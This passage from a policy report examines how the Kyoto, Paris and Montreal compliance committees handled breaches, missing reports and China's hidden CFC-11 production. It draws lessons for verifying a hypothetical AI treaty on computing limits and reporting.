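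The committee received the case on 31 December 2007 and held a hearing on 4 and 5 March 2008. Greece reported progress, but the branch still had doubts about the staff's competence and about what would happen when the contractor next changed. It issued a preliminary finding on 6 March and confirmed it on 17 April by eight votes to one. Greece had just submitted its next inventory on time, but the branch did not accept one punctual report as proof that the system worked. Greece submitted a plan in July, which the branch rejected in October as not detailed enough. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol*, Greece submitted revised documents that month and regained its rights on 13 November, almost seven months after losing them.

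Croatia's case was more a dispute with the expert reviewers over the size of its allowance than a failure of capacity. Croatia held out for two years after the finding. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012) records that Croatia accepted the reviewers' figure on 27 December 2011. Six weeks later the branch restored its trading rights. The case suggests that suspension can lead a government to change its position as well as fix its paperwork. But Croatia also signed its treaty of accession to the European Union in December 2011, so it may have had other reasons for ending the dispute.

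In June 2012, Lithuania asked the enforcement branch to restore its rights. The branch refused in July, waited for reviewers to visit the country in September, and restored the rights in October. It did this even though it lacked a quorum at four of its six meetings in the year to October 2012, so absent members had to vote electronically. The committee blamed the poor attendance partly on the UNFCCC's refusal to pay travel costs for all committee members.

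Liechtenstein's case was about the emissions limit itself. In 2024, according to UNFCCC, expert reviewers concluded that the country's emissions in the second period were too high. Yet much of the remedy was again administrative. The branch said it could find Liechtenstein in compliance once the country's registry could retire enough permits, permanently setting them aside against its emissions (UNFCCC, 2025). Governments never agreed on a third commitment period, so there was no later allowance to deduct from.

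### The facilitative branch's only formal case

In May 2006 South Africa, on behalf of a large group of developing countries, submitted a complaint about 15 parties that were late with their national communications, the periodic reports on their climate policies and emissions. The 15 included Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Russia. The committee's officers sent the complaint to the facilitative branch, which had to decide whether to take it up.

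The UNFCCC's *Experience of the facilitative branch of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee* (2017) records that the branch decided not to proceed against Latvia and Slovenia because they had already submitted their reports. For the other 13, neither a proposal to proceed nor a proposal not to proceed won three-quarters of the votes. When all ten members vote, a proposal needs eight votes, so a branch split seven to three cannot open a case or close it. The branch had no power to punish anyone, but its members still could not agree to consider offering help.

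Governments gave the facilitative branch little work after that. By mid-2017, no country had reported itself, and the enforcement branch had never referred a case to it. Ukraine asked for a referral in 2016, but the enforcement branch refused, as it had refused others, because Ukraine had not resolved its failure to meet mandatory requirements. In 2007 and 2009, the committee asked the meeting of the parties what it could do about late reports and got no clear answer.

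Kyoto's lack of self-reports contrasts with Montreal, where a party that came forward could hope for money and a plan. A Kyoto party that admitted to a faulty inventory would go before the enforcement branch and might lose its trading rights. Kyoto did not need self-reports to find faulty inventories, since expert reviewers would probably catch them anyway, but its design gave governments little reason to ask for help early.

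### Canada

Canada first came before the enforcement branch in April 2008 because expert reviewers had found it had no working registry. Canada blamed domestic procurement procedures, which it had started only in July 2007. An independent assessment found the registry sufficiently compliant on 12 June, two days before the hearing, and the branch dropped the case on 15 June.

Canada still objected to a sentence in the decision stating that the registry had been out of compliance when the reviewers published their report. It argued that the branch could rule only on whether a country "is" in compliance, not on whether it had been, and asked the branch to delete the sentence. The branch regarded the case as closed and published the objection in its annual report. The sentence carried no penalty, so Canada evidently cared about the finding itself.

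The emissions limit was a much bigger problem. Canada had promised to keep its emissions for 2008–2012 at 6% below its base-year level. By 2011 they were on course to be 21% above it, and Canada had told reviewers that it did not plan to make significant use of permit trading to close the gap.

The deduction would have been large. If Canada's base-year emissions are set at 100 units, its allowance was 94 a year, or 470 over the five years. At 121 a year it would have emitted 605, an excess of 135, and the branch would have deducted 175.5. If Canada had accepted another five-year allowance of 470, the deduction would have left it with 294.5, or about 59 a year, less than half of what it was emitting.

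In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was leaving the protocol. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the commitment period ended and well before anyone could assess its emissions for the whole period.

The facilitative branch wrote to Canada on 9 February 2012. It noted the projections, offered a dialogue in writing or at a meeting, and asked whether Canada wanted advice. Canada replied on 5 April that it would no longer be a party when the committee assessed compliance, so there was "little value in further engagement". Most of its letter described its climate policies and its support for a new agreement covering all major emitters. The branch's chairperson answered in May that Canada was still a party and that the branch would publish the letters. Canada agreed, and the branch closed the matter in October.

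This was hardly a fair test of facilitation. The facilitative branch had been responsible for early warnings since 2006, but it did not settle how to issue them until February 2012, with less than a year of the commitment period left. By then Canada had given notice of withdrawal. An offer of advice in 2008 might have achieved more, although advice was unlikely to close a gap of 27 percentage points.

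### Did the penalties help?

Supporters of enforcement can point to five countries in the table that lost their trading rights and recovered them after fixing a fault or, in Croatia's case, dropping a dispute. Four of the five were former communist countries, whose emissions had generally fallen steeply after 1990. Such countries often had permits to sell, so suspension could cost them money.

The branch found Slovakia non-compliant but did not suspend its trading rights, and Slovakia submitted its plan in five weeks. Ukraine, Romania, Greece and Lithuania, which had all lost their rights, took between eight and fourteen weeks. One country proves little, and submitting a plan is not the same as repairing an inventory, but perhaps a public finding and a deadline would have been enough for some of the others, even without suspension. Canada also finished its registry without losing its trading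 rights, though under the threat of a finding.

The opposing view is that the penalties worked only on minor faults and drove out Canada, whose emissions mattered far more. The deduction gave Canada a reason to leave, but it cannot have been the only reason, because Canada could have avoided it by staying in the protocol and refusing a second limit, as Japan did. Withdrawal also spared Canada a formal finding that it had broken its promise, which its objection in 2008 suggests it would have minded. If so, a committee that could only publish findings might have lost Canada too.

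Suspending trading rights probably led some countries to fix their compliance problems sooner. The evidence that penalties caused Canada to withdraw is weaker, but the penalties did not keep it in the treaty or reduce its emissions.

### Exit and incentives in an AI treaty

Canada's withdrawal shows the danger of a long delay between a breach and its consequences. Leaving a treaty does not normally cancel a state's responsibility for earlier breaches, but Kyoto measured compliance over five years, and Canada left before that period ended. An AI treaty could assess compliance every month or quarter, so that a state could not greatly exceed its limits and then leave before being assessed. Each party could also pay a deposit on joining and forfeit it if found in breach, even if it had already withdrawn.

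Kyoto's deduction would be a poor model for a compute limit. Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide later roughly makes up for an extra tonne now, but if a developer trains a forbidden model this year, deducting 1.3 times the excess computing power from next year's allowance doesn't remove the model. A government in an AI race would gladly accept a slightly larger cut later in exchange for more computing power now.

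The suspension of trading rights is a better model because it withdrew a benefit that the treaty had created and that depended on the duty in question. Other countries had a good reason to refuse permits from a state that could not measure its emissions. An AI treaty could create a similar benefit by having its members recognise one another's safety tests. Suppose a company in Tervia can sell its model in forty countries with one certificate from Tervia's testing agency. If expert reviewers found that the agency had lost most of its specialists, the other members would stop accepting its new certificates until the agency passed a second review. The company would then have a strong reason to press its government to rebuild the agency.

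Loss of market access would work best as a penalty against governments whose companies want to sell abroad. It would do little to stop a secret military project, or a leading power that valued a forbidden AI model above its exports. Under Kyoto, Canada had little to fear from being excluded from the permit market because it planned to make little use of it.

### Comparisons still to make

Researchers could test the effect of suspension by comparing how quickly countries fixed similar faults in their inventories. Expert teams also review inventories under Kyoto's parent convention, which has no enforcement branch and includes countries that never joined Kyoto, such as the United States. If countries with permits to sell fixed faults much faster than countries with none, and faster than countries outside Kyoto, the threat to their trading rights would be the most likely reason. If all three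 groups took about the same time, expert review and publicity probably prompted most of the repairs.

Cabinet papers from 2011 could show historians whether the ministers who decided to withdraw Canada worried most about the deduction, a public finding of breach, the price of permits, or the absence of emissions limits on the United States and China. If they scarcely discussed the deduction, a more lenient committee would probably not have kept Canada in the Protocol.

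## Missing reports as the main caseload, and the Paris Agreement's committee

Governments dropped Kyoto's penalties when they wrote the Paris Agreement's compliance rules, so the record of the agreement's committee is the best evidence of what a purely facilitative procedure can do. In April 2025 the committee opened 208 cases at one meeting, compared with twelve enforcement cases in Kyoto's whole history. All 208 concerned documents that governments had failed to submit. Governments have since submitted most of these documents, but many would probably have done so anyway.

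### Which cases the committee can open

Article 15 of the Paris Agreement sets up a committee of experts that must work in a "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. It has 12 members: two from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the small island states and one from the least developed countries. They decide by consensus if possible and otherwise by a three-quarters vote.

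The committee automatically opens a case, based on the secretariat's records, when a party fails to meet any of the following duties. Every party must submit a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and keep a current one on a public register. Most must also file transparency reports on their emissions and progress, and all must take part in sessions where other parties question them. Developed countries must publish forecasts of the climate finance they will provide. Because nobody has to complain, this process avoids the deadlock that followed South Africa's complaint under Kyoto.

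In cases it opens automatically, the committee is not allowed to consider what a document contains, so a country could close a case about a missing plan by submitting one that would let emissions double. The United States had submitted its plan and mandatory reports when it left the agreement in January 2026, so the committee had no open case about either.

The committee can examine the content of a party's reports only if expert reviewers find "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules and the party consents. By July 2026 it had considered 43 expert reviews, but UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) shows that members were still discussing what "significant and persistent" meant. Parties can also refer themselves to the committee. According to C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, the committee can also raise systemic problems, meaning difficulties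 that many parties share, with the annual conference.

Once a case is open, the committee can discuss the difficulty with the party, put it in touch with bodies that provide money or training, make recommendations, or suggest an action plan and help write it. In automatic cases it can also issue a finding of fact, such as a formal statement that a plan is missing, but none of these measures penalizes a party beyond embarrassment.

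### The record since the 2025 deadline

The first transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024 and new climate plans on 10 February 2025. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), 24 of the 195 parties had submitted a plan by 4 April, six of them after the deadline. The committee opened a case for each of the other 171. It opened 37 more cases for missing reports, and many parties had a case of each kind.

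The following table shows how the numbers fell, using the committee's own reports.

| End of meeting | Parties without a new plan | Parties missing mandatory reports | Parties that had answered no letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | 171 | 37 | Letters not yet sent |
| 18 July 2025 | 163 | 33 | Not stated |
| 2 October 2025 | 130 | 28 | Over 45 |
| 27 March 2026 | 55 | 15 | 28 |
| 10 July 2026 | 45 | 14 | 12 |

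More plans arrived in the autumn. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for the climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, counted 163 parties with new plans on 9 November. A later UNFCCC draft counted 167 on 18 November, which would leave 27 of the 194 remaining parties without one. Governments never adopted either draft. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final version, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. The dispute was not about the number of parties with new plans.

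The least developed countries and small island states, which have the strongest reasons for not reporting, may file transparency reports when they choose, so they were not among the 14 parties with missing reports in July. Of the 119 parties that had to report, 105 had filed everything, while 28 of the 75 that could choose had filed. The difference in filing rates may reflect the duty to report, the difference in capacity, or both.

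Governments that answered the committee's letters gave reasons much like those Chayes and Chayes would expect. They cited late or insufficient funding, missing emissions data, staff changes, slow procurement and long internal approvals, and some cited armed conflict. These reasons are plausible, but the committee mostly had to take them on trust. It also learned nothing about why the parties that didn't reply had failed to file.

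### How much the committee contributed

At the March 2026 meeting, the secretariat's legal director, Christine Adam, credited the committee's efforts with helping to drive "the resolution of 50" cases opened in 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026). The evidence for this is mainly that governments sent the documents after the committee wrote to them.

The timing of the submissions suggests causes other than the committee's cases. Only eight parties submitted plans in the 15 weeks after the committee opened those cases. The rate then rose to about three a week until October, but the committee was not the only body asking for plans. Its deadline for replies, 22 September 2025, fell two days before a UN summit at which leaders were expected to announce their plans. Another 75 parties submitted between October and March, a period that included the annual climate conference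 in Brazil. The European Union and its 27 member states account for 28 of these, because they filed a single joint plan in November, after a long internal argument over the EU's targets. Between March and July 2026, when no conference was near, the rate fell to ten plans in 15 weeks. Four more arrived in the nine days after 9 November, during the Antalya conference.

The previous round of plans, due in February 2020, offers a rough comparison, because the committee was only starting work then and opened no similar wave of cases. The secretariat counted 75 parties with new or updated plans at the end of 2020 and 143 by mid-October 2021, 20 months after the deadline. At the same point in the current round, October 2026, the number was probably about 160. If nothing else had changed between the rounds, the committee's work would explain perhaps 15 or 20 parties' plans, rather than a hundred.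 But the pandemic delayed the earlier round, and many governments then had a looser duty, which allowed them to update an existing plan. Both differences suggest that the committee's effect was even smaller.

Nature plans give a weaker comparison. *COP17* (Dunne, 2026) found that 58% of countries had submitted new pledges on nature loss two years after the deadline. If the Antalya draft is right, the figure for climate plans was 86% after 21 months. The biodiversity convention has no compliance committee to follow up with late governments, but climate plans also get far more attention from presidents and prime ministers.

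The committee's letters seem to have produced replies. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it sent several reminders, and only one party replied about its plan. In March it decided to write individually to the 28 silent parties, and 16 parties had replied about their plans by July. The letters may not have been the only cause, because the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, also wrote to all parties on 1 June, and the committee had let it be known that it might name governments that stayed silent. A reply is also much easier to produce than a plan. Some governments missed the dates they had promised, and the committee had to write to them again.

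So far, the Paris record is mostly evidence about how parties respond to reminders. The committee has provided too little assistance to conclude that assistance does not work. It held virtual consultations with four parties in autumn 2025, since it had no money to meet them in person. One had submitted its plan by March, and the other three still had open cases in July. A fifth party asked for a consultation but did not confirm that it would attend. The committee did not finish its guide to sources of help until July 2026, 17 months after the deadline for plans.

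### Montreal's missing data

Victor found that much of the early work of the Montreal Protocol's committee also concerned missing and incomplete data, before the first cases about chemical limits arrived in 1995. The secretariat could spot a missing figure without waiting for a party to raise it. Reporting was poor at first, but nearly all of the protocol's 198 parties now report each year.

The Montreal Protocol had two advantages that the Paris committee lacks. Its fund paid developing countries to build the offices that collect the data, and countries needed figures to show what they should be paid to phase out. The parties could also threaten to withhold money, as they did with Mauritania. Better reporting under Montreal is therefore good evidence that conditional assistance works, but weaker evidence of what letters alone can achieve.

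The Paris committee can refer a government to a fund, but it does not control the money. If it could pay for a missing emissions inventory and hold back the last instalment until the government submitted the report, it would give the government a reason to finish while remaining facilitative in tone.

### The dispute over naming

In March 2026 the committee discussed whether its next report should name parties that had neither filed the missing documents nor answered any letter. Members disagreed and put off the decision. In July, 12 parties were still in that position. Members again disagreed about naming them, and invited them to a consultation at the next meeting, on 1–4 September. The members agreed to discuss at that meeting whether to name the 12 in the annual report, depending on how the parties responded. UNFCCC (2026) listed the annual report on the September agenda.

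The committee's published reports do not set out the arguments, but its mandate supports both sides. The committee has to be transparent, and a finding that a government has not answered is a fact. But it also has to be non-punitive, and officials in a country at war may have more urgent work than answering its letters. A government that expects to be shamed may also be less willing to talk.

Naming would reveal only which governments had ignored the committee. The register of climate plans is public, so anyone can already work out who has not submitted one. Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) was able to report, for example, that Oman had published its plan after the July meeting. Naming is therefore a mild measure, but its effect is also limited, since a government could stay off the list by sending a short letter and still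 submit no plan. The committee could prevent this by also naming any party that misses a date the party itself proposed.

The Antalya conference did not settle what plans should contain either. *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the EU, the UK, the small island states, the least developed countries and others wanted future plans to be quantifiable and comparable, while China, India and the African and Arab groups, among others, stressed each government's right to design its own. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) lists the issue among those on which governments reached no consensus. Even if governments let the committee judge plans, it would have no agreed standard to judge them by. Governments have a chance to change the committee's rules in November 2027,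 when the first review of those rules is due.

### Why paperwork fills the docket

The rules partly explain why missing reports are the main caseload. If a committee can open cases only over missing documents, the number of cases is little guide to how often parties fail in other ways. But reporting cases were also common under the Montreal Protocol, whose committee could consider breaches of every kind, so the rules cannot be the whole explanation.

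A secretariat can easily detect a missing report by checking submissions against a deadline, whereas it might need inspectors to find an illegal factory. A missing report is also hard to dispute. A government can argue for years about whether its emissions estimates are sound, as Croatia did, but it cannot easily claim to have filed a report when it did not. Most reports also take much less work than changing the conduct they describe. A country may need a few specialists and a year to compile an emissions inventory, but decades to replace its power stations. Governments are therefore more willing to let a committee pursue them over reports, and the committee can show results.

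But even simple duties can be disputed. The agreement requires "successive" climate plans, and members of the committee disagreed about whether a new plan had to run to a later date than the old one. They also disagreed about who must file finance forecasts, which the committee would need to know for a trigger to work automatically. Some would rely on whether a party calls itself a developed country in its own report, and others on a list in the 1992 climate convention. None of the 208 cases concerned those forecasts.

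### An automatic trigger for AI reports

An AI treaty could copy the Paris trigger for reports that have a fixed due date, such as an annual inventory of large computing sites. The drafters would need to specify who must report, by when, and what a complete report must include. The secretariat could then open a case the day after the deadline, without any government having to accuse another.

Requiring a report from every party would be simpler than requiring one only from states with more than 10,000 advanced chips. With that threshold, the secretariat would need to know how many chips each state had before it could tell whose report was missing. If every party had to report, those with no large sites could submit a single line saying so. Tervia, the invented country from earlier sections, could do this in an afternoon. If a large site later turned up there, the government could not claim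 that it had never been asked about one.

Incident reports need a different arrangement because nobody knows when an incident will happen. If Tervia reports nothing for a year, its companies may have had no serious incidents, its regulator may not have heard about one, or its government may be hiding one. The treaty could require a quarterly report even when there are no incidents to list, and a missing report would automatically open a case. The ministry would have to sign each report, and falsely stating "none" would be more serious than failing to report.

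A trigger should also lead to more than another reminder. Under the Paris rules, if a party has not filed its transparency report within 12 months of the deadline, the secretariat arranges for other parties to question it anyway, at the next available session. An AI treaty could apply the same principle sooner. If a government failed to declare its computing sites, inspectors could start a provisional inventory from chip sales, customs records and electricity use, and ask the government to correct it. The government would then gain little by withholding its figures.

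The Paris timetable may be tolerable for a plan covering ten years of emissions, but it would be much too slow for a declaration about a site that could complete a forbidden AI training run in 35 hours. The committee opened its cases almost eight weeks after the deadline for plans, decided on individual letters to silent parties after 13 months, and invited the last 12 of them to a consultation after 17 months.

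### Which silences should cause alarm

Most late reports under an AI agreement would probably be innocent. Three months after the Paris Agreement's deadline for transparency reports, about 31% of the parties required to file had not done so. Suppose that 100 states must file an inventory under an AI agreement and two of them are hiding a large computing site. If the 98 honest states were late at the same rate, about 30 of them would be late. Even if both cheating states were late too, they would make up only two of the 32 late states, or about 6%.

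Long silence would be more informative. About 6% of the Paris parties were still ignoring the committee in July 2026. If six honest states and both cheats did the same, a quarter of the silent states would be cheating. This assumes that cheats stay silent, but a careful government with something to hide would do better to report on time and leave it out. An inspector who looked only at late reports could then miss the cheating altogether.

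A missing report is most suspicious when a false one would be risky. If chip makers give inspectors the serial numbers of everything they sell, Tervia risks being caught if it submits an inventory that omits 20,000 chips, so it may prefer to submit none. If nobody can check the inventory, a country that is cheating has no reason to withhold it, so a missing inventory is more likely to mean that an office is understaffed.

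The response should also depend on the state's AI capability. If a state with no large data centres misses a report, the response is less urgent and can be a phone call and an offer of training. If a state with several leading developers misses the same report, inspectors should ask about it within days, because a shortage of staff is a less likely cause and the possible harm is greater. Inspectors should also look for selective gaps. A ministry that files complete returns for nine sites and nothing for the tenth evidently knows how to report, as does a government that has reported on time for years and stops just after a large shipment of chips.

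None of this would prove a violation, but it would help a committee decide whether to respond first with a training course, a visit, or both. The managerial school's sympathy is reasonable for most late reporters, but the committee should not extend it equally to all of them.

### Testing the letters

The Paris committee could measure its own effect after the second transparency reports fall due on 31 December 2026. It could send the usual notice to every late party, then draw lots to decide which ones receive an individual letter first. If 40 parties were late, 20 would receive the letter in April and the other 20 in August. If 14 of the first group and five of the second had filed by August, the letters would almost certainly be the reason for the gap. If the figures were ten and eight, the letters would probably have had little effect. The delay would be short, and a committee with few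 staff cannot give every case the same attention at once, though some members might still object to treating parties differently.

If donors provided the money, the same method could compare sending a letter with offering paid help. This would come closer to testing the managerial school's claim, because that school recommends removing the obstacle as well as asking about it. The effect of naming parties is harder to test because only 12 are silent. If the committee names them, researchers could check whether they file sooner than late parties that replied and so were not named, although the two groups probably differ in other ways.

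Interviews with officials in the governments that submitted late would help to explain why their plans arrived in 2025 and 2026. These officials know when drafting began, what delayed it and whether a minister ever saw the committee's letter. If most governments had a draft awaiting approval before the first letter came, the committee may have sped up some submissions by a few weeks but caused very few.

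## Whether a compliance committee can catch hidden cheating

A committee that relies on governments' own reports can tell when a report is missing, but usually not when it is false. The clearest test is CFC-11, a gas whose production the Montreal Protocol banned worldwide from 2010. From about 2013, firms secretly made and used thousands of tonnes of it a year. Atmospheric scientists and undercover investigators exposed them in 2018, and the protocol's Implementation Committee seems never to have made a finding about the cheating. Emissions then fell back to their earlier level without any penalty under the treaty, so both supporters and critics of facilitation can cite the case.

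### How scientists noticed

Manufacturers used CFC-11 to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. Old foam and equipment still hold a large stock, which scientists call the "bank", and it leaks out slowly. With no new production, emissions should shrink as the bank empties.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions had risen, based on air samples from remote sites run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

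Two other measurements pointed to new emissions. Northern air contains slightly more CFC-11 than southern air because most of the sources are in the north, and this difference had grown by half. After 2012, CFC-11 levels at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii also began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases in autumn, when much of the pollution there comes from Asia. The levels of those other gases had risen and fallen together since at least 2009.

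The team used a simple model of the atmosphere to calculate that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000 to 67,000. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could also have slowed the decline. Based on more detailed simulations, these changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase. They could not account for all of it, because the gap between north and south did not widen in any simulation that held emissions constant.

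The bank was an unlikely source because it would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Demolishing old buildings should have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making the gas without reporting it. Their evidence pointed to eastern Asia but did not identify a country.

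### The foam makers

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, followed this lead to China, where it bought foam chemicals online and had them tested. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concluded that CFC-11 was widely used in China's rigid foam industry. EIA had evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces, and executives told its investigators that its use was common.

Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, gives EIA's explanation of the motive. China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and in 2013 it began to phase out HCFC-141b, the gas that had replaced CFC-11 in foam. The price of HCFC-141b rose, and some manufacturers secretly went back to CFC-11. If this explanation is right, the treaty's phase-out of HCFC-141b made it more profitable to violate the earlier phase-out of CFC-11.

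EIA gave the Chinese authorities the names of 19 firms in June and early July 2018, then handed out its report at a meeting of the parties in Vienna. China's delegation called the report "baseless accusations". The delegation said nine of the firms had shown no sign of CFC-11 and most of the other investigations were still open.

China's position had changed by November. Inspectors had visited 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in the products of ten, as well as two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. China told the other parties that its system for monitoring these chemicals was "extremely weak". EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2018) called the campaign unprecedented, which carries some weight because EIA had made the accusation. China ran a second campaign in 2019. It also gave inspectors portable detectors and offered rewards for tips, and it raised the penalties in 2024.

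In 2019, Matt Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They explain how in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan record pollution arriving from the mainland, and the researchers used weather data to simulate the paths it had taken. Emissions from eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before the rise, accounting for at least 40–60% of the global increase. According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, China's environment ministry disputed the result but agreed to build a monitoring network.

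| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The worldwide ban on production takes effect |
| About 2013 | Emissions begin to rise |
| November 2017 | Montzka's team submits its paper |
| 16 May 2018 | The paper appears in *Nature* |
| July 2018 | EIA publishes its investigation, and China disputes it |
| August–October 2018 | China carries out its first nationwide inspections |
| 2019 | Rigby's team traces about half the increase to eastern China, and global emissions return to their earlier level |
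| February 2021 | Two papers in *Nature* confirm the fall |

### The fall, and the tonnes nobody found

*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) combined measurements from two independent networks. It found that emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, slightly below the 2008–2012 average. The link between CFC-11 and other industrial gases at Mauna Loa also disappeared in 2019. These changes came before the pandemic slowed industry. The companion paper found a large drop in emissions from eastern China, which accounted for about 60% (± 30 percentage points) of the global fall.

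Nobody has identified the source of the remaining CFC-11 emissions. *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*, from the American environmental group NRDC, suggests that they probably came from somewhere the monitoring stations do not cover.

Most of the secret production is also unexplained. Foam traps much of the gas used to make it, so production must have been larger than the extra emissions. Montzka and colleagues (2021) estimated this production at 25,000–100,000 tonnes a year worldwide between 2013 and 2018. The 29.9 tonnes that Chinese inspectors found in their first campaign is about 0.1% of the lowest estimate for a single year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a raid finds only what is in stock that day, but the gap is still very large. Yang notes that the three factories found in the two campaigns were small and hidden, and takes this as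 a sign that firms had not returned to CFCs on a wide scale. The atmospheric measurements make it more likely that inspectors missed most of the producers, or that most had shut down before inspectors arrived.

The secret production added an estimated 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of gas to the bank, which will leak for decades. EIA (2021) was still urging the parties to find out how large the emissions and the bank were.

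### Why the committee made no finding

Yang concludes that China avoided "formal attribution and penalty". In November 2018 the parties asked their scientific and technical panels to keep investigating, and urged every party to ensure that the phase-out lasted. IISD reports that delegates agreed to "definitively quantify, locate and halt these emissions". China later sent progress reports to the executive committee of the Multilateral Fund, so the body that provides funding handled the follow-up.

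The Implementation Committee had little evidence to act on, because it compares the production a party reports with that party's limit, and China had reported almost no production. Another party could have filed a complaint against China, but Yang mentions none that did.

EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) summarises a 2019 paper in which the protocol's secretariat described the gaps. The parties had never defined or treated illegal production, illegal use or most illegal trade as compliance issues. They had also not agreed how to handle polyols, the foam ingredients that suppliers often sell with the blowing gas already mixed in. The Chinese firms had concealed CFC-11 by mixing it into polyols.

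EIA adds that, unlike under Kyoto and Paris, no independent experts check the parties' figures. Such experts might well have missed CFC-11 too, because the secret factories were not in the Chinese government's own records. Their checks could matter more for legal production. In 2023 chemical companies made 222,190 tonnes of "phased-out" CFCs, almost all as raw material for other products, which the protocol allows. Diverting 6% of that would match the entire rise in CFC-11 emissions by weight.

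Trade records provide a partial check, because a false import figure should differ from the exporter's figure. But only 96 of the 167 parties that reported imports in 2024 named any source countries, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. This check would also have missed any CFC-11 that firms made and used inside one country.

The parties have made modest improvements. In 2024 they approved $400,000 to assess sites for new monitoring stations. In July 2025, at the parties' request, the Implementation Committee had systemic compliance problems on its agenda. But reporting illegal trade is still voluntary, and the parties have not carried out the review of the non-compliance procedure they had planned to hold by the end of 2003.

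### What a clean record is worth

The committee's recent work shows that it can detect incomplete reporting. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) notes that 15 parties had left cells blank in their figures for 2023 where they should have written zero. The secretariat wrote to ask what the blanks meant. This check would not catch a government that reported zero while its companies secretly made CFC-11.

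The committee also asked North Korea to explain an excess of a few hundredths of a tonne that the country had itself reported, although the committee had never ruled on thousands of tonnes that no government had reported. North Korea reported producing 24.81 weighted tonnes of refrigerants in 2021 against a maximum of 24.80, and consuming 58.03 against 58.00. UNEP records that in July 2025 the committee noted "with serious concern" that North Korea had still not explained the difference. North Korea had by then reported further excesses, so the committee had reason to be strict.

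The cases that reach the committee are not a fair sample of all breaches. Suppose that ten states exceed a limit by accident and report it, while five exceed it deliberately and hide it. The committee helps the ten, and all of them return to compliance. Its files then contain only accidental breaches that were resolved with help, although a third of all the breaches were deliberate and are still going on. Such records cannot support the managerial school's claim that few breaches are deliberate, but they do not show that many are.

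The value of a clean record depends on how well inspectors could have detected a breach, not on how many reports states file. If five of 100 states are secretly cheating and nobody can detect it, all 100 have clean records, and the chance that a state with a clean record is cheating is 5%, the same as before anyone looked. If inspectors catch half of the cheats, that chance falls to about 2.6%. If they catch nine in ten, it falls to about 0.5%.

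### Self-correction or luck

CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, described the episode as the first known substantive violation of the protocol. But Russia had openly exceeded its limits in the 1990s, so the new element was secret production large enough to detect in the global atmosphere. Montzka said the protocol appeared to have passed "a major test".

The outcome supports Montzka. The parties discussed the evidence without imposing a penalty, China cracked down, and global emissions returned to normal within about a year of the first inspections. A formal accusation might have led China to spend that year defending itself, as it did for a few days in Vienna.

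China still faced some pressure. Japan warned in Vienna that it might find it difficult to keep up its contributions to the Multilateral Fund if developing countries were still producing the gas, and China has received more from the fund than any other country. Although the treaty's treatment of China was facilitative, China used inspections and prosecutions against its own foam makers.

The crackdown may not explain the whole drop in CFC-11 emissions either. NRDC notes that emissions of two chemicals linked to CFC-11 production began to fall shortly before CFC-11 emissions did. Some factories may therefore have stopped making CFC-11 before anyone exposed them. Montzka and colleagues still think stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere probably explains the drop.

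Critics can reply that the non-compliance procedure played no part in discovering the CFC-11 violation. One party called it alarming that outsiders had caught it. Scientists had measured CFC-11 regularly since the 1970s, and the protocol has a standing panel to assess such work, so the discovery was not quite luck. But the circumstances were favourable. The gas lasts for decades and mixes through the whole atmosphere, and two stations happened to be downwind of eastern China. An increase of 4,000 tonnes a year would have been smaller than the margin of error in the 2018 paper. Even the actual increase, which was much larger, went on for about five years before the paper appeared.

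Both readings are partly right, because they concern different stages. The case is good evidence that a cooperative response can work once a breach is known, at least when the government is willing to act against the firms responsible, but poor evidence that a facilitative committee can uncover the breach. Independent detection has to come first, since a committee cannot offer help with a problem it does not know about, and a government has less reason to accept help while it can still deny the problem. China did this on a small scale in Vienna, where it rejected EIA's accusations until its own inspectors had found the gas.

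The case is less informative about a government that is itself cheating. China's government had probably not known about the secret production, and the country lost little by ending it. A government running a forbidden project would already know about it, and would mainly learn from outside evidence what to hide better.

### A substitute for the atmosphere

Computing releases no distinctive substance that spreads through the air and that a monitoring station as far away as Hawaii could identify. A data centre gives off heat whether it is training a forbidden model or running an online shop, so heat alone would not reveal a violation. An AI agreement would have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

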